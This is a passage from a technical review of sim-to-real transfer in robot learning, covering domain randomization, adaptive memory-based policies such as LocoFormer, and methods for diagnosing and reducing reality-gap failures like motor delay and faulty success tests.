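5. The cycle repeats. Between these tests, the policy trains in simulators with every parameter drawn from the current ranges.

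Testing at the ends of the range makes sense because the policy is most likely to struggle there, and an average over the whole range could hide this. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Training included unrealistic values, such as gravity of 14, partly because Akkaya and colleagues hypothesised that with enough variety, a network of limited size can't memorise a separate solution for every simulator, and so has to learn to adjust during the run.

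They compared ADR with manually tuned ranges on a simpler task, in which the robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. Both policies trained for about 14 days with the same computing power and settings. In simulation, the manually tuned policy averaged 42.5 successes and the ADR policy 40.5, though this test used the ranges the manually tuned policy had trained on. On the real hand, the manually tuned policy averaged 2.7 and the ADR policy 13.3. Longer, larger-scale ADR training raised the real-world average to 32. Each real-world average comes from only 10 trials, but the ranking in simulation was clearly a poor predictor of the ranking on hardware.

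Starting with narrow ranges also saved training time. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the wide ranges took longer to master than the narrow ones, and the ADR run improved faster than any of them. They suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy trained on the widest ranges from the start would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

### Testing whether the hand adapted

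A policy could succeed across many simulators without adapting by moving in a way that works for most cubes. To check for this, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each and interfered after the 10th and 30th flips.

Without interference, the time per flip settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. The timing figures include only trials that completed all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest simulators would have dropped out of the average early, and the average time would have improved even if the policy had learned nothing.

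Erasing the policy's memory slowed the next flip, but later flips got faster again. The physics had not changed and the cube was already in a good position, so the loss of stored information probably caused the slowdown.

In another set of trials, the researchers kept the hand's memory but drew new physical parameters. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but the hand failed more often than it did after losing its memory, presumably because it continued with movements suited to the old physics.

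Akkaya and colleagues also disabled a random joint partway through. Failures jumped, then declined over the following flips, but the hand never did quite as well as one whose joint had been disabled from the start, and neither matched an undamaged hand. They suggest that the memory may have become less adjustable by then, or that the hand with the earlier fault had more time to learn about it.

They then used a small separate network to predict from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a run and rose above 80% within a few seconds. For cube mass in the Rubik's task, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass matters less for slow, deliberate flips. Variety in training also appeared to matter. Across four block-turning policies with increasingly wide training ranges, accuracy for cube size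 after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% to 83%. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

### Results on the real hand

In the main test, the real hand had to fully scramble a solved cube using a fixed sequence of 43 flips and rotations. This is as hard as solving a scrambled cube but easier to set up. Most tests used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position and orientation. Each row below gives the results of 10 trials.

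| Training | Face angles from | Average successful moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, best policy after months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy failed the full scramble in 8 of 10 trials with the sensor cube and in all 10 with cameras alone. A small chance of failure on each move compounds over a long sequence. If a hand has a 96% chance of completing each move, independently of the others, it will complete 43 moves in a row only about 17% of the time.

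With equal training, ADR had only a small advantage on this task, and neither policy completed even half the scramble. The policy that succeeded had trained for several months at larger scale, accumulating about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Akkaya and colleagues also changed the simulator and the network during those months, so the success can't be attributed to ADR alone.

The experiments with erased memory, new physics and broken joints all took place in simulation. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several moves under each condition, but they did not measure how often it did so. It is reasonable to infer that the real hand adapted as the simulated one did, but they did not test this directly.

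### Adaptive Agent: the same approach in virtual worlds

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used similar methods to train an agent in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent knew its goal but did not always know all the rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. It trained on one to six trials of each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds apiece, and kept its memory between trials. On new tasks, it could experiment early on and then use what it had found, improving about as fast as trained human players.

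Here the curriculum selects whole tasks instead of widening ranges. One version filters out unsuitable tasks by comparing the agent's score on each new task with the score of a policy that does nothing. Another keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent seems to have the most left to learn. It estimates this from the last trial only, because a task is still easy for an adaptive agent if the agent fails at first and then reliably works out the answer.

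Plain recurrent networks, which RL² uses as memory, did not adapt in this world. Adding attention fixed this, and Transformer-XL, a transformer built for long histories, performed best. All the experiments took place in virtual worlds, so they did not test transfer to a physical machine.

### LocoFormer: walking in unfamiliar bodies

The robotics company Skild AI applied this approach to real robots in *LocoFormer* in September 2025. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that generates two-legged and four-legged robots, some with wheels. The program varies their joints, masses and centres of mass over much wider ranges than is usual in robot training, and it doesn't use the exact measurements of any robot on the market. All the robots share one format with a slot for every joint a robot might have, and each robot uses the slots that apply to it.

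The policy gets no description of its body. Liu and colleagues argue that a description would require careful measurement of every robot and would become inaccurate as the robot wears. Other researchers still provide one, which in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) includes joint positions, torque limits and trunk mass. Training in that paper also widens the randomization ranges as performance improves, much as ADR does.

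In *LocoFormer*, each training episode consists of several trials with the same body, and the policy's memory carries over between them. The robot has a practice period, in which it can fall and restart any number of times, followed by a final trial. The length of the practice period, called the adaptation budget, varies at random between zero and a maximum. With a long budget, the policy can use its early falls to walk better later. But sometimes the budget is zero and the policy has to walk immediately, which discourages it from relying on practice it may not get. Training begins with short trials and small budgets, then increases both.

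The long memory comes from Transformer-XL, which keeps down the cost of attending to a long history. It divides the history into segments, in this case of 128 steps, and saves the internal results from the previous segment. Each layer reads the saved results of the layer below, and those already contain information from the segment before that. Six layers can therefore reach back six segments beyond the current one:

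$$(6+1)\times128=896\text{ steps}$$

At 50 steps per second, this gives the limit of about 18 seconds mentioned earlier. On the robot, however, each layer can directly use only the latest 255 steps, or about 5 seconds. Older information helps only if the saved results still contain it.

### The simulated test on ten unseen robots

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten existing robots, none of which had appeared in training. Each robot had to head for a random goal in 1,000 settings with rough ground and extra randomization. The score measures the distance the robot covered towards the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.96 is not a 96% success rate.

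| Controller | Average of ten robots | G1 (humanoid) | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | Spot (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LocoFormer*, at once | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| *LocoFormer*, after 5 seconds of adaptation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Short-memory policy told the body's geometry | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
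| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In simulation, one policy performed almost as well as ten specialists. It could adapt during the test, so the "at once" scores already include some adaptation. For most robots, 5 more seconds improved the scores only slightly. TRON1 benefited most because it is hard to balance and often fell in its early trials.

The other rows are harder to interpret. The policy that was given the robot's geometry had a memory of only 64 steps, or about 1.3 seconds at the same control rate. It did well on G1 and Spot but very badly on TRON1. Liu and colleagues blame the short memory for its weaker average, but the policy also received different inputs from *LocoFormer*, and the table includes no version that differs only in memory length.

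The recurrent network's poor score suggests that this network did not work well with Liu and colleagues' training procedure and range of bodies, but it doesn't show that recurrent memory is unsuitable for robots. OpenAI's robot hand relied on recurrent memory, and in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, a recurrent network of the same type predicted body parameters slightly more accurately than a transformer did.

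A separate experiment gives better evidence that experience helps, because it varied only the practice time. Liu and colleagues doubled the randomization ranges and ran 50,000 simulated episodes for each practice time. All four types of body stayed upright longer when given more practice. The researchers also recorded the network's internal activity on four humanoid bodies. The activity looked alike during the first second but had separated into distinct clusters by 5 seconds, even though the policy received no description of any body. This fits with what Akkaya and colleagues found in the memory of the robot hand.

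### What the real-robot demonstrations establish

Liu and colleagues then ran the same policy on four real robots made by Unitree, without retraining or tuning it. Besides locking a knee, they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, which switched to walking and went back to rolling when they released the wheels. A robot on stilts took a few unsteady steps before walking normally, and another adjusted its gait to carry extra mass. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot at first and later moved forward by swinging its thighs widely. The main text gives the time for this adaptation as 7 to 8 seconds, while a figure caption gives it as tens of seconds.

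They report no number of attempts, failure rate or comparison with another controller for any of this. If the footage is genuine, the policy walked on stilts at least once on a physical robot, which no simulated score could show. But demonstrations like these can't establish how reliable a policy is, because the developer chooses which runs to publish. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one good video in ten attempts.

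Demonstrations are also weak evidence about causes. The locked wheels are the most convincing case, because the gait changed when the wheels locked and changed back when they were free. With the locked knee, a robust policy that did not adapt might also have recovered. In the hardest demonstration, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first trial and walked on its third. Memory of the earlier falls could explain this, but so could a luckier start. Repeating the trials many times with the memory cleared between attempts would help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI ran a similar test in simulation.

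Other researchers have been stricter about what a sequence of attempts can show. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra generated movements for a humanoid robot's controller. It made five attempts at one obstacle course, keeping written summaries of its progress, falls and collisions. The researchers count these as a single adaptation trajectory rather than five independent trials, because the attempts built on each other. The model also received an example of walking before the fifth attempt, so experience alone could not explain any improvement on that attempt.

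### When reward alone produces exploration

To find out how its body works, a robot may have to take actions that lower its reward in the short run. The rewards for the OpenAI hand, Adaptive Agent and *LocoFormer* contained no bonus for gathering information. A policy trained without such a bonus may still explore, depending on how often it can use what it learns.

Suppose a robot has a familiar gait that scores 6 points per attempt. An untried gait has a 30% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores nothing, for an average of 3. With only one attempt, the robot should use the familiar gait. With ten attempts on the same floor, it can try the new gait once and then use whichever is better. It expects 3 points from the first attempt and 7.2 from each of the rest, for a total of 67.8, compared with 60 if it never experiments. Experimenting gives a higher expected total whenever the robot has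 at least four attempts. If the robot can't remember the result, experimenting doesn't help, no matter how many attempts it has.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this reasoning by removing one condition at a time. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose actions in two simple games. In one, it repeatedly picked among three slot machines with unknown odds. In the other, it crossed a small grid with holes to reach a goal. Each game was repeated for several episodes before a new one replaced it. A score of 0 equals random play, and 1 equals the play of someone who already knows the game. Memory is measured in tokens, each a small piece of the record of actions, observations and rewards.

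| Condition | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 repeats on average, 1,024 tokens of memory | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 repeats | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 repeats | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| No regular repetition (average of 1) | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 30 repeats, 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 30 repeats, 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 30 repeats, 32 tokens | −0.05 | not reported |

The advantage over random play disappeared without repetition or without enough memory. Longer episodes require more memory. A window of 256 tokens was ample for the slot machines but far too short for the grid, where each episode takes many more steps.

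Rentschler and Roberts had also expected a third condition to be necessary, that training gives the agent credit for rewards in later episodes. When they removed this credit, the agent still explored the slot machines and scored about as well as before, but its score on the grid dropped from 0.67 to 0.41. They suggest, but have not proved, that the network's estimates vary with the details of its history in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, a classical method that draws plausible odds for each machine from the current evidence and plays the machine with the best odds.

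The experiments are small, and the agent learned from recordings of randomly chosen actions, so its training data already included plenty of exploration. A robot policy that gathers its own training data, however, may never try the action that would have been informative. Even with the random recordings, some runs on the grid never found the goal, and others stopped exploring after reaching it by luck.

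A walking robot's memory has to reach back far enough to include its earlier attempts. The two-legged robot without ankle motors falls quickly, so several attempts can fit into *LocoFormer*'s 18-second memory. A robot that spends a minute on each attempt would lose the start of the first attempt before beginning the second. It would need a longer memory, or saved summaries like those in METTA.

Training must also account for the damage that experiments could do to a real machine. If a fall only briefly reduces the reward, the policy may learn to fall as a way to get information, and on hardware one such fall could end the run. A designer can prevent this by simulating breakage, or by penalising hard impacts heavily enough that the policy learns to get the information in safer ways.

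## Finding out why a policy fails on the real machine

When a policy does well in simulation but badly on hardware, the failure alone rarely shows which difference between the two caused it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the chosen grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the arm may have moved too late. Each fault needs a different repair, and retraining on more varied simulations may fix none of them.

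A policy that adapts still needs this diagnosis. If every simulated motor responded instantly, training would not have rewarded the policy for learning to detect a slow one.

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. A 2026 monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also titled *Physical AI*, adds two causes that are easier to miss: situations that training never covered, and a test of success in simulation that doesn't match success on the real machine.

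### Errors in the simulated physics

Contact is a common source of error in manipulation. Real surfaces deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computation, simulators typically reduce a contact to a few points with a simplified friction rule. As a result, a grasp that held in simulation can slip on the robot, or a part that slid into place in simulation can jam.

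Errors in simulating contact can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated robot that put a can in a basket. The simulator calculated that the can overlapped the basket wall, and correcting the overlap in a single physics step threw the can out at 22 metres per second. The benchmark recorded a failure. When the researchers replayed the same actions but spread the correction over several steps, the episode passed the benchmark's success test.

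Most simulators also treat robots as rigid. Real links bend and vibrate under load, so a hand may end up slightly off the position calculated from the joint angles, and may keep shaking after a quick move. Wrong values for mass, inertia or friction usually show up as overshoot or undershoot. For example, a force that accelerates a 1-kilogram object at 2 metres per second squared accelerates a 1.25-kilogram object at 1.6, so a policy trained on the lighter object will move the heavier one too little.

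Few simulators model the battery. Its voltage drops when the motors draw heavy current, and the motors' maximum torque drops with it. The robot may walk normally but fall short on a jump or a quick recovery step, particularly if the battery is old. Heat and wear change motors, gears and sensors more gradually, so a robot that worked well at first may shake or drift off course hours or weeks later under the same policy.

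Even with the right equations, a simulator has to advance time in small steps, and each step adds a little error. Explicit Euler, the simplest stepping method, makes a frictionless pendulum gain energy. If the pendulum swings 1.6 times a second and each step lasts a millisecond, its swings grow by about 5% every second. Simulators can reduce the error with better methods or smaller steps, but this takes more computation. The typical symptom is that short movements transfer well to the real machine, while long ones get steadily worse.

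### Errors in sensing, actuation and timing

Many simulators add independent random noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next and depend on movement, temperature or the surface in view. This difference matters for any policy that combines readings over time. Averaging 100 readings with independent errors of about 1 centimetre reduces the error to about 1 millimetre, but averaging doesn't help if all the readings share the same 1-centimetre error. A policy trained on independent noise may therefore rely too much on past readings and repeatedly reach for the same wrong place.

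Cameras and depth sensors also distort what they record. Lenses bend straight lines and produce flare, and many cameras capture an image row by row, which makes fast-moving objects look slanted. Depth sensors often return nothing for shiny or transparent surfaces. These failures tend to depend on the lighting or the material, so a robot might pick up cardboard boxes reliably but miss drinking glasses.

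Simulated motors often produce the commanded torque instantly. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, lists the effects this leaves out. Real motors respond late and lose torque at high speed. Static friction holds a joint still until the force is large enough to move it. Gears have backlash, a slight play between their teeth, so a joint pauses whenever the motor reverses. Many drives also have a dead zone in which small commands produce no movement. A policy that attempts a fine correction may get no response, push harder, and then overshoot the target, so the robot jitters around it.

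The ball-catching arm in *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026) would miss without a correction for delay. It began to respond 35 milliseconds after a command and then caught up gradually, with a time constant of 25 milliseconds. Together these would make it lag a steadily moving target by 60 milliseconds, or 30 millimetres at half a metre per second. In the tests, every catch had an error of 15.6 millimetres or less, and every miss had an error of at least 16.9.

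The manufacturer's firmware, the built-in software that runs the motors, may also smooth or limit commands before they take effect. The robot then responds sluggishly or oscillates, even though the policy's commands look reasonable in the log. Users often can't inspect the firmware.

Many simulators hide delay because they advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. A real robot keeps moving while the policy computes, so when the command arrives, the robot has already left the position it was meant for. In the simulated manipulation tests of *Homeward* (2026), the success rates of unmodified policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when the policies acted on observations a quarter of a second old. These policies plan several movements at a time, so with old observations they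 repeated movements that the robot had already made.

Other system differences produce more abrupt symptoms. A real robot may slow to a stop after losing several data packets, or stop at a virtual wall that exists only in its safety software. If training included neither, the policy may keep issuing commands as though the robot were still moving. A mismatched control rate changes the speed of every movement. If each command moves a hand by 1 centimetre and training ran at 50 commands a second, a computer that sends only 40 will move the hand at 40 centimetres a second instead of 50.

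### Untrained situations and faulty success tests

Even when the simulator is accurate, a policy can fail on the real machine if training left out the objects, layouts or starting positions it meets there. These failures cluster around the conditions that were left out. Suppose that a robot succeeds with 90% of familiar objects and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and that one object in five is unfamiliar. Its overall success rate is 76%, which looks like mild general weakness. Sorting the trials by object would show that the failures are concentrated among the unfamiliar ones, whereas a slow motor would probably affect every object.

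The success test can also be wrong. The Shanghai monograph *Physical AI* describes a simulated insertion task that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. A policy trained on this test isn't rewarded for securing the part. On hardware, it may repeat its simulated movements exactly and still fail to secure the part. Modeling friction more accurately or using faster motors won't help, because the policy is already doing what training rewarded.

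### How training and feedback enlarge small errors

Simulator errors would do less harm if they affected good and bad policies equally. Training, however, selects for policies that score well, and an error in a policy's favour raises its score. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the resulting overestimate simulation optimization bias. If $\hat J(\theta)$ is the estimated return of a policy with weights $\theta$, then

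$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J(\theta)\Big]\;\geq\;\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\theta)\big]$$

The left side is the average, across many imperfect simulators, of the score of whichever policy looks best in each one. The right side is the highest average score any single policy can get across those simulators. It equals the best true return if the simulators' errors average out to zero.

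Suppose two policies would each earn 10 points on the real machine. The simulator scores each one 2 points too high or too low, independently and with equal probability, so its errors average zero. The higher of the two scores is 12 unless both errors are negative, so it averages 11. With ten such policies, the highest score averages almost 12, but whichever policy the developer picks will still earn 10. Reinforcement learning compares far more than ten behaviours, and it can also pick a worse one because the simulator scores it too high.

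A simulator's high average accuracy does little to prevent a policy from failing on the real machine. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that a simulator can predict 99% of transitions correctly and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural networks trained to simulate ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using 10,000 recorded moments of walking. The networks predicted unseen recordings accurately, but the training data contained no falls, and the networks almost never predicted one. Policies trained in simulators made of a single network fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes run in a conventional physics simulator.

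The failed policies had also moved far outside the recorded data, with imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of a successful policy. This fits the explanation that training led the policies into a region where the networks were wrong and falling was not penalized. But the evidence is descriptive, and a more direct test would be to add falls to the recordings and retrain.

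Feedback can enlarge an error too, because each action changes what the policy faces next. Suppose a policy copies an expert and makes a mistake on one step in a thousand. If it recovers at once, it spends an average of half a step off course in a 500-step task. If its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it never recovers, it spends an average of 107 steps off course, compared with only 5 in a 100-step task. For small error rates, the number of steps off course grows roughly with the square of the task's length. *Physical AI* summarises an analysis in which this is the worst case for copied policies. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have practised recovering from their own mistakes, but only from those the simulator could produce.

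### A worked example: the effect of an unmodelled delay

A very simple controller can show selection and feedback working together. It has to bring a position error $e$ to zero, and it commands a velocity in the opposite direction to the error:

$$\text{velocity}=-k\,e$$

If the command takes effect immediately, the error shrinks exponentially for any positive $k$, and a larger $k$ shrinks it faster. With $k=20$ per second, the error falls to 37% of its previous value every 50 milliseconds. If 20 is the highest value allowed and the reward is higher for faster correction, training will set $k$ to 20.

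Now let the real machine respond after a delay $d$. The velocity at time $t$ depends on the error as it was at time $t-d$:

$$\frac{de(t)}{dt}=-k\,e(t-d)$$

The system is on the edge of stability when it can oscillate forever without growing or shrinking. To find that edge, try $e(t)=\cos(\omega t)$, where $\omega$ sets how fast the error oscillates. The rate of change on the left is $-\omega\sin(\omega t)$, and the right side is $-k\cos(\omega t-\omega d)$. For these to match at all times, the delay must shift the wave by a quarter of a cycle, so $\omega d=\pi/2$, and the sizes must agree, so $\omega=k$. The edge is therefore at $kd=\pi/2$, or about 1.57, and the loop is stable only if

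$$kd<\frac{\pi}{2}$$

For $k=20$, the longest tolerable delay is just under 79 milliseconds. The table compares this controller with a more cautious one, with both starting from a constant error.

| Delay | $k=20$ per second | $k=6$ per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fast, no overshoot | Slower, no overshoot |
| 60 ms | $kd=1.2$: oscillates, and each swing is about two thirds the size of the last | $kd=0.36$: no overshoot |
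| 100 ms | $kd=2.0$: oscillates, and each swing is nearly 40% larger than the last | $kd=0.6$: overshoots by about 12%, then settles |

Of the two controllers, the one with $k=20$ performs better in a simulator without delay, but on a machine with a 60-millisecond delay, the one with $k=6$ removes an error about four times as fast. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls such a reversal a performance flip and recommends checking for it, because choosing a controller by its simulation results would then mean deploying the worse one.

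The example also shows how a policy can start to fail even though nobody has changed it. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, the fast controller wobbles but reaches its target. If a busier computer adds another 20 milliseconds, the same controller becomes unstable. The limit of $\pi/2$ applies only to this simple loop, because real motors lag as well as delay, and speed limits stop oscillations from growing forever.

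### Isolating one cause on hardware

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a small twin-hulled boat, the Kingfisher, to steer over floating waste. They measured the signals that reached the motor controllers and traced a failure to the boat's microcontroller, which limited how quickly thrust commands could change. Going from full reverse to full forward took up to 2 seconds.

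They then trained one policy in a simulator that included this limiter and another in a simulator without it. They ran matched tests of both policies on the water and in a second simulator that included the limiter. Each test used the same 15 target positions, and an attempt succeeded if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. In two of the tests, they also delayed the boat's position estimate by 100 milliseconds. Excess turning is how far the boat rotated beyond the turn needed to face the target.

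| Training and test condition | Success in simulation | Success on the water | Excess turning, simulation / water (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter in training | 100% | 100% | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Limiter in training, position delay in the test | 100% | 100% | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| No limiter in training | 93% | 73% | 2.22 / 2.15 |
| No limiter in training, position delay in the test | 67% | 60% | 2.31 / 2.06 |

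Each test had only 15 targets, so the success rates are imprecise. The fall from 100% to 73% on the water is only four misses, which could conceivably be bad luck. The turning figures are much stronger evidence, because a policy trained without the limiter swung from side to side about ten times as much, and by nearly the same amount in both settings. The second simulator reproduced this swinging because it included the limiter, the suspected cause.

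The delay did no noticeable harm to the policy trained with the limiter. A tenth of a second is short for a slow boat, and the limiter could hold back a command for 20 times as long. The lowest success rates of all occurred when the same delay was combined with the missing limiter. Testing each fault separately could therefore have missed part of the problem.

Batista and colleagues also found that equal success rates can hide a difference in effort. With a 5.2-kilogram load mounted off centre, the boat reached every target both in simulation and on the water, but it used about 15% more effort per metre on the water. They attribute this to extra drag and shifts in balance that the simulator did not capture.

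In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) examined controller gains, which researchers often copy from one robot to the next. A learned policy usually outputs target positions, and a low-level controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring with a damper. The gains set the spring's stiffness and the damper's strength. With suitable tuning, reinforcement learning found successful policies at every combination of gains that they tried, but stiff and heavily damped settings made transfer to real robots worse. The harm from stiffness fits the delay example, where a larger $k$ leaves less room for delay, but that example doesn't explain the harm from heavy damping.

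Other hardware results identify the cause of failure less precisely. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a policy for a wheeled drone transferred to the real machine only when training accounted for both a 20-millisecond observation delay and the behaviour of the motors, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. A long delay also does not always cause a large performance gap. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) tested a remotely operated arm with delays that varied between 90 and 290 milliseconds. The arm's average tracking error was 3.7 centimetres in simulation and 4.5 centimetres on the real machine. However, this system was designed for delay, and its learned policy made only small corrections to an existing controller.

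### A diagnostic procedure

Replaying recorded commands is a good place to start because it takes the policy out of the test. An engineer records the commands from a real run, sends exactly the same commands to the simulator from the same starting state, and compares the two movements. Aljalbout and colleagues give a measure of the difference:

$$E_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

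Here $s_t^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_t^{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real states at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. A large value indicates a large reality gap, but the shape of the difference is more useful for finding the cause.

| Real movement compared with the simulated one | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Same shape, but later | Delay |
| Slower to build up, or rising at a fixed maximum rate | Motor lag or a hidden limit |
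| No movement for small commands or just after reversing | Dead zone, static friction or backlash |
| Right timing, wrong size | Wrong mass, friction or motor strength |
| Matches at first, then weakens during hard or long use | Battery or heat |
| Matches throughout | Sensing, an untrained situation or the success test |

The choice of commands matters because slow movements in free space show little about how fast a motor can respond, and a heavier load can look much like a weaker motor. The Shanghai monograph *Physical AI* recommends quick reversals to test the motors, controlled pushes to test friction, and lifting known loads to test inertia. Engineers can later use these measurements to correct the simulator.

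Replays have limits too. Small differences grow quickly when a robot is balancing, so short segments are more useful than whole runs. Some simulators give different results when they repeat the same run, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes, so the engineer should repeat each replay before attributing a mismatch to the simulator's physics. Even a good match covers only the movements in the recording. The learned ANYmal simulators, for example, matched their recordings well but were useless for training.

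To test the sensors, the engineer can recreate recorded situations in the simulator and give the policy the real camera images or joint readings instead of the simulated ones. If the policy's commands change markedly, the sensing error affects this policy, and swapping one sensor at a time shows which one is responsible. If the policy has memory, the engineer has to swap the whole recent history, because a single real image among simulated ones might have little effect.

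Batista and colleagues made the opposite swap. In their tests on the water, they took the target positions from a program and did not use the camera, so mistakes in recognising objects could not explain the missed targets.

Engineers need to measure delay directly, from the moment a sensor takes a reading to the moment the resulting command takes effect. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* recommends reporting the whole distribution of delays rather than just the average, because occasional long delays may cause most of the failures. Timing each stage separately shows where the delay comes from. On the boat, processing a camera image took 248 milliseconds on average. Removing glare from the image took 180 of these and the neural network that detected objects took only 43, so a faster network would have helped very little.

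After taking these measurements, the engineer can gradually increase the delay in the simulator to see where performance starts to drop. This test should include disturbances. In *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026), a simulated policy with a 10-millisecond delay balanced a pendulum in 97.4% of runs on a still board, but in 71.8% under the hardest board movements.

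People also need to check the success labels against what physically happened, ideally from video and in both simulation and reality. In one real-robot run in *DeepInsight II* (2026), the task failed at the handover between two software modules, even though each module reported success. The robot's estimate of its own position had drifted by 10 to 20 centimetres, which used up at least half of the handover's 20-centimetre tolerance.

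*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to distinguish failures caused by untrained situations from those caused by simulator errors. The robot uses a learned model to predict the result of each action, such as whether an object will end up inside a box. When a prediction is wrong, the robot rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the action. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator was right and the learned model needs training on more such scenes. If the results differ, the robot attributes the failure to the reality gap.

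This test assumes that nothing on the robot has broken and that nobody disturbed the scene. It also depends on how accurately the scene was reconstructed. A camera can't show how heavy a box is, for example, so a mismatch may come from the rebuilt scene rather than from the simulator's general physics.

The best way to confirm a likely cause is to change only that one thing and look for the same symptom, as Batista and colleagues did with the limiter. A higher success rate after a fix is weaker evidence, because a more cautious policy might raise it whatever the original fault was.

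Falls are often the least informative part of a robot's log. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator using data from Digit, a humanoid robot that kept falling backwards. Adding the falls to the data did not solve the problem, because an unstable robot can fall in many ways. The moments before it loses balance are probably more useful, since the original error has had less time to grow.

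Software can help search those moments. *RAPT* (2026) detects unusual behaviour in humanoid robots and suggests a cause from 21 categories, based on joint and movement data and sometimes a camera image. Its researchers tested the diagnosis on 16 real failures. It also helped them find controller gains that differed between simulation and the robot, a mistake that could be fixed in minutes once found.

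## Reducing the gap between simulation and reality, and where each remedy fails

Mismatched settings like those controller gains are easy to correct, so an engineer would normally look for them first. Wrong physical values and effects missing from the simulator take more work. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into those that bring the simulator and the machine closer together and those that prepare the policy for the remaining difference. It makes sense to start with the first kind, because a policy that has to tolerate a large gap is usually somewhat slower or less precise.

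### Aligning the software

The engineer runs the same controller code in the simulator and on the robot, at the same rate and with the same filters, speed limits and safety checks. This removes differences in system design and some differences in actuation.

The control rate matters even if the code is identical in simulation and on the robot. Suppose a smoothing filter moves a command 20% of the way to its new value on every cycle. After 11 cycles it has covered just over 90% of the distance. That takes 55 milliseconds at 200 cycles a second but 220 milliseconds at 50, so if a policy is trained at the faster rate and deployed at the slower one, the real robot will respond more slowly than the simulated one did.

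A single missing component can do as much harm as a wrong rate, as with the boat's hidden thrust limiter.

Alignment fails when the engineer doesn't know about a component or can't copy it, which is common with a manufacturer's firmware. The engineer then has to measure the component's effect and model it like any other part of the physics. Changing the robot's behaviour can also help. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend faster low-level controllers, which correct disturbances sooner, and slower movements, which reduce the effect of delays and of errors in the simulated masses. Slower movements aren't possible in tasks that require speed, such as catching a ball.

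### Identifying physical parameters

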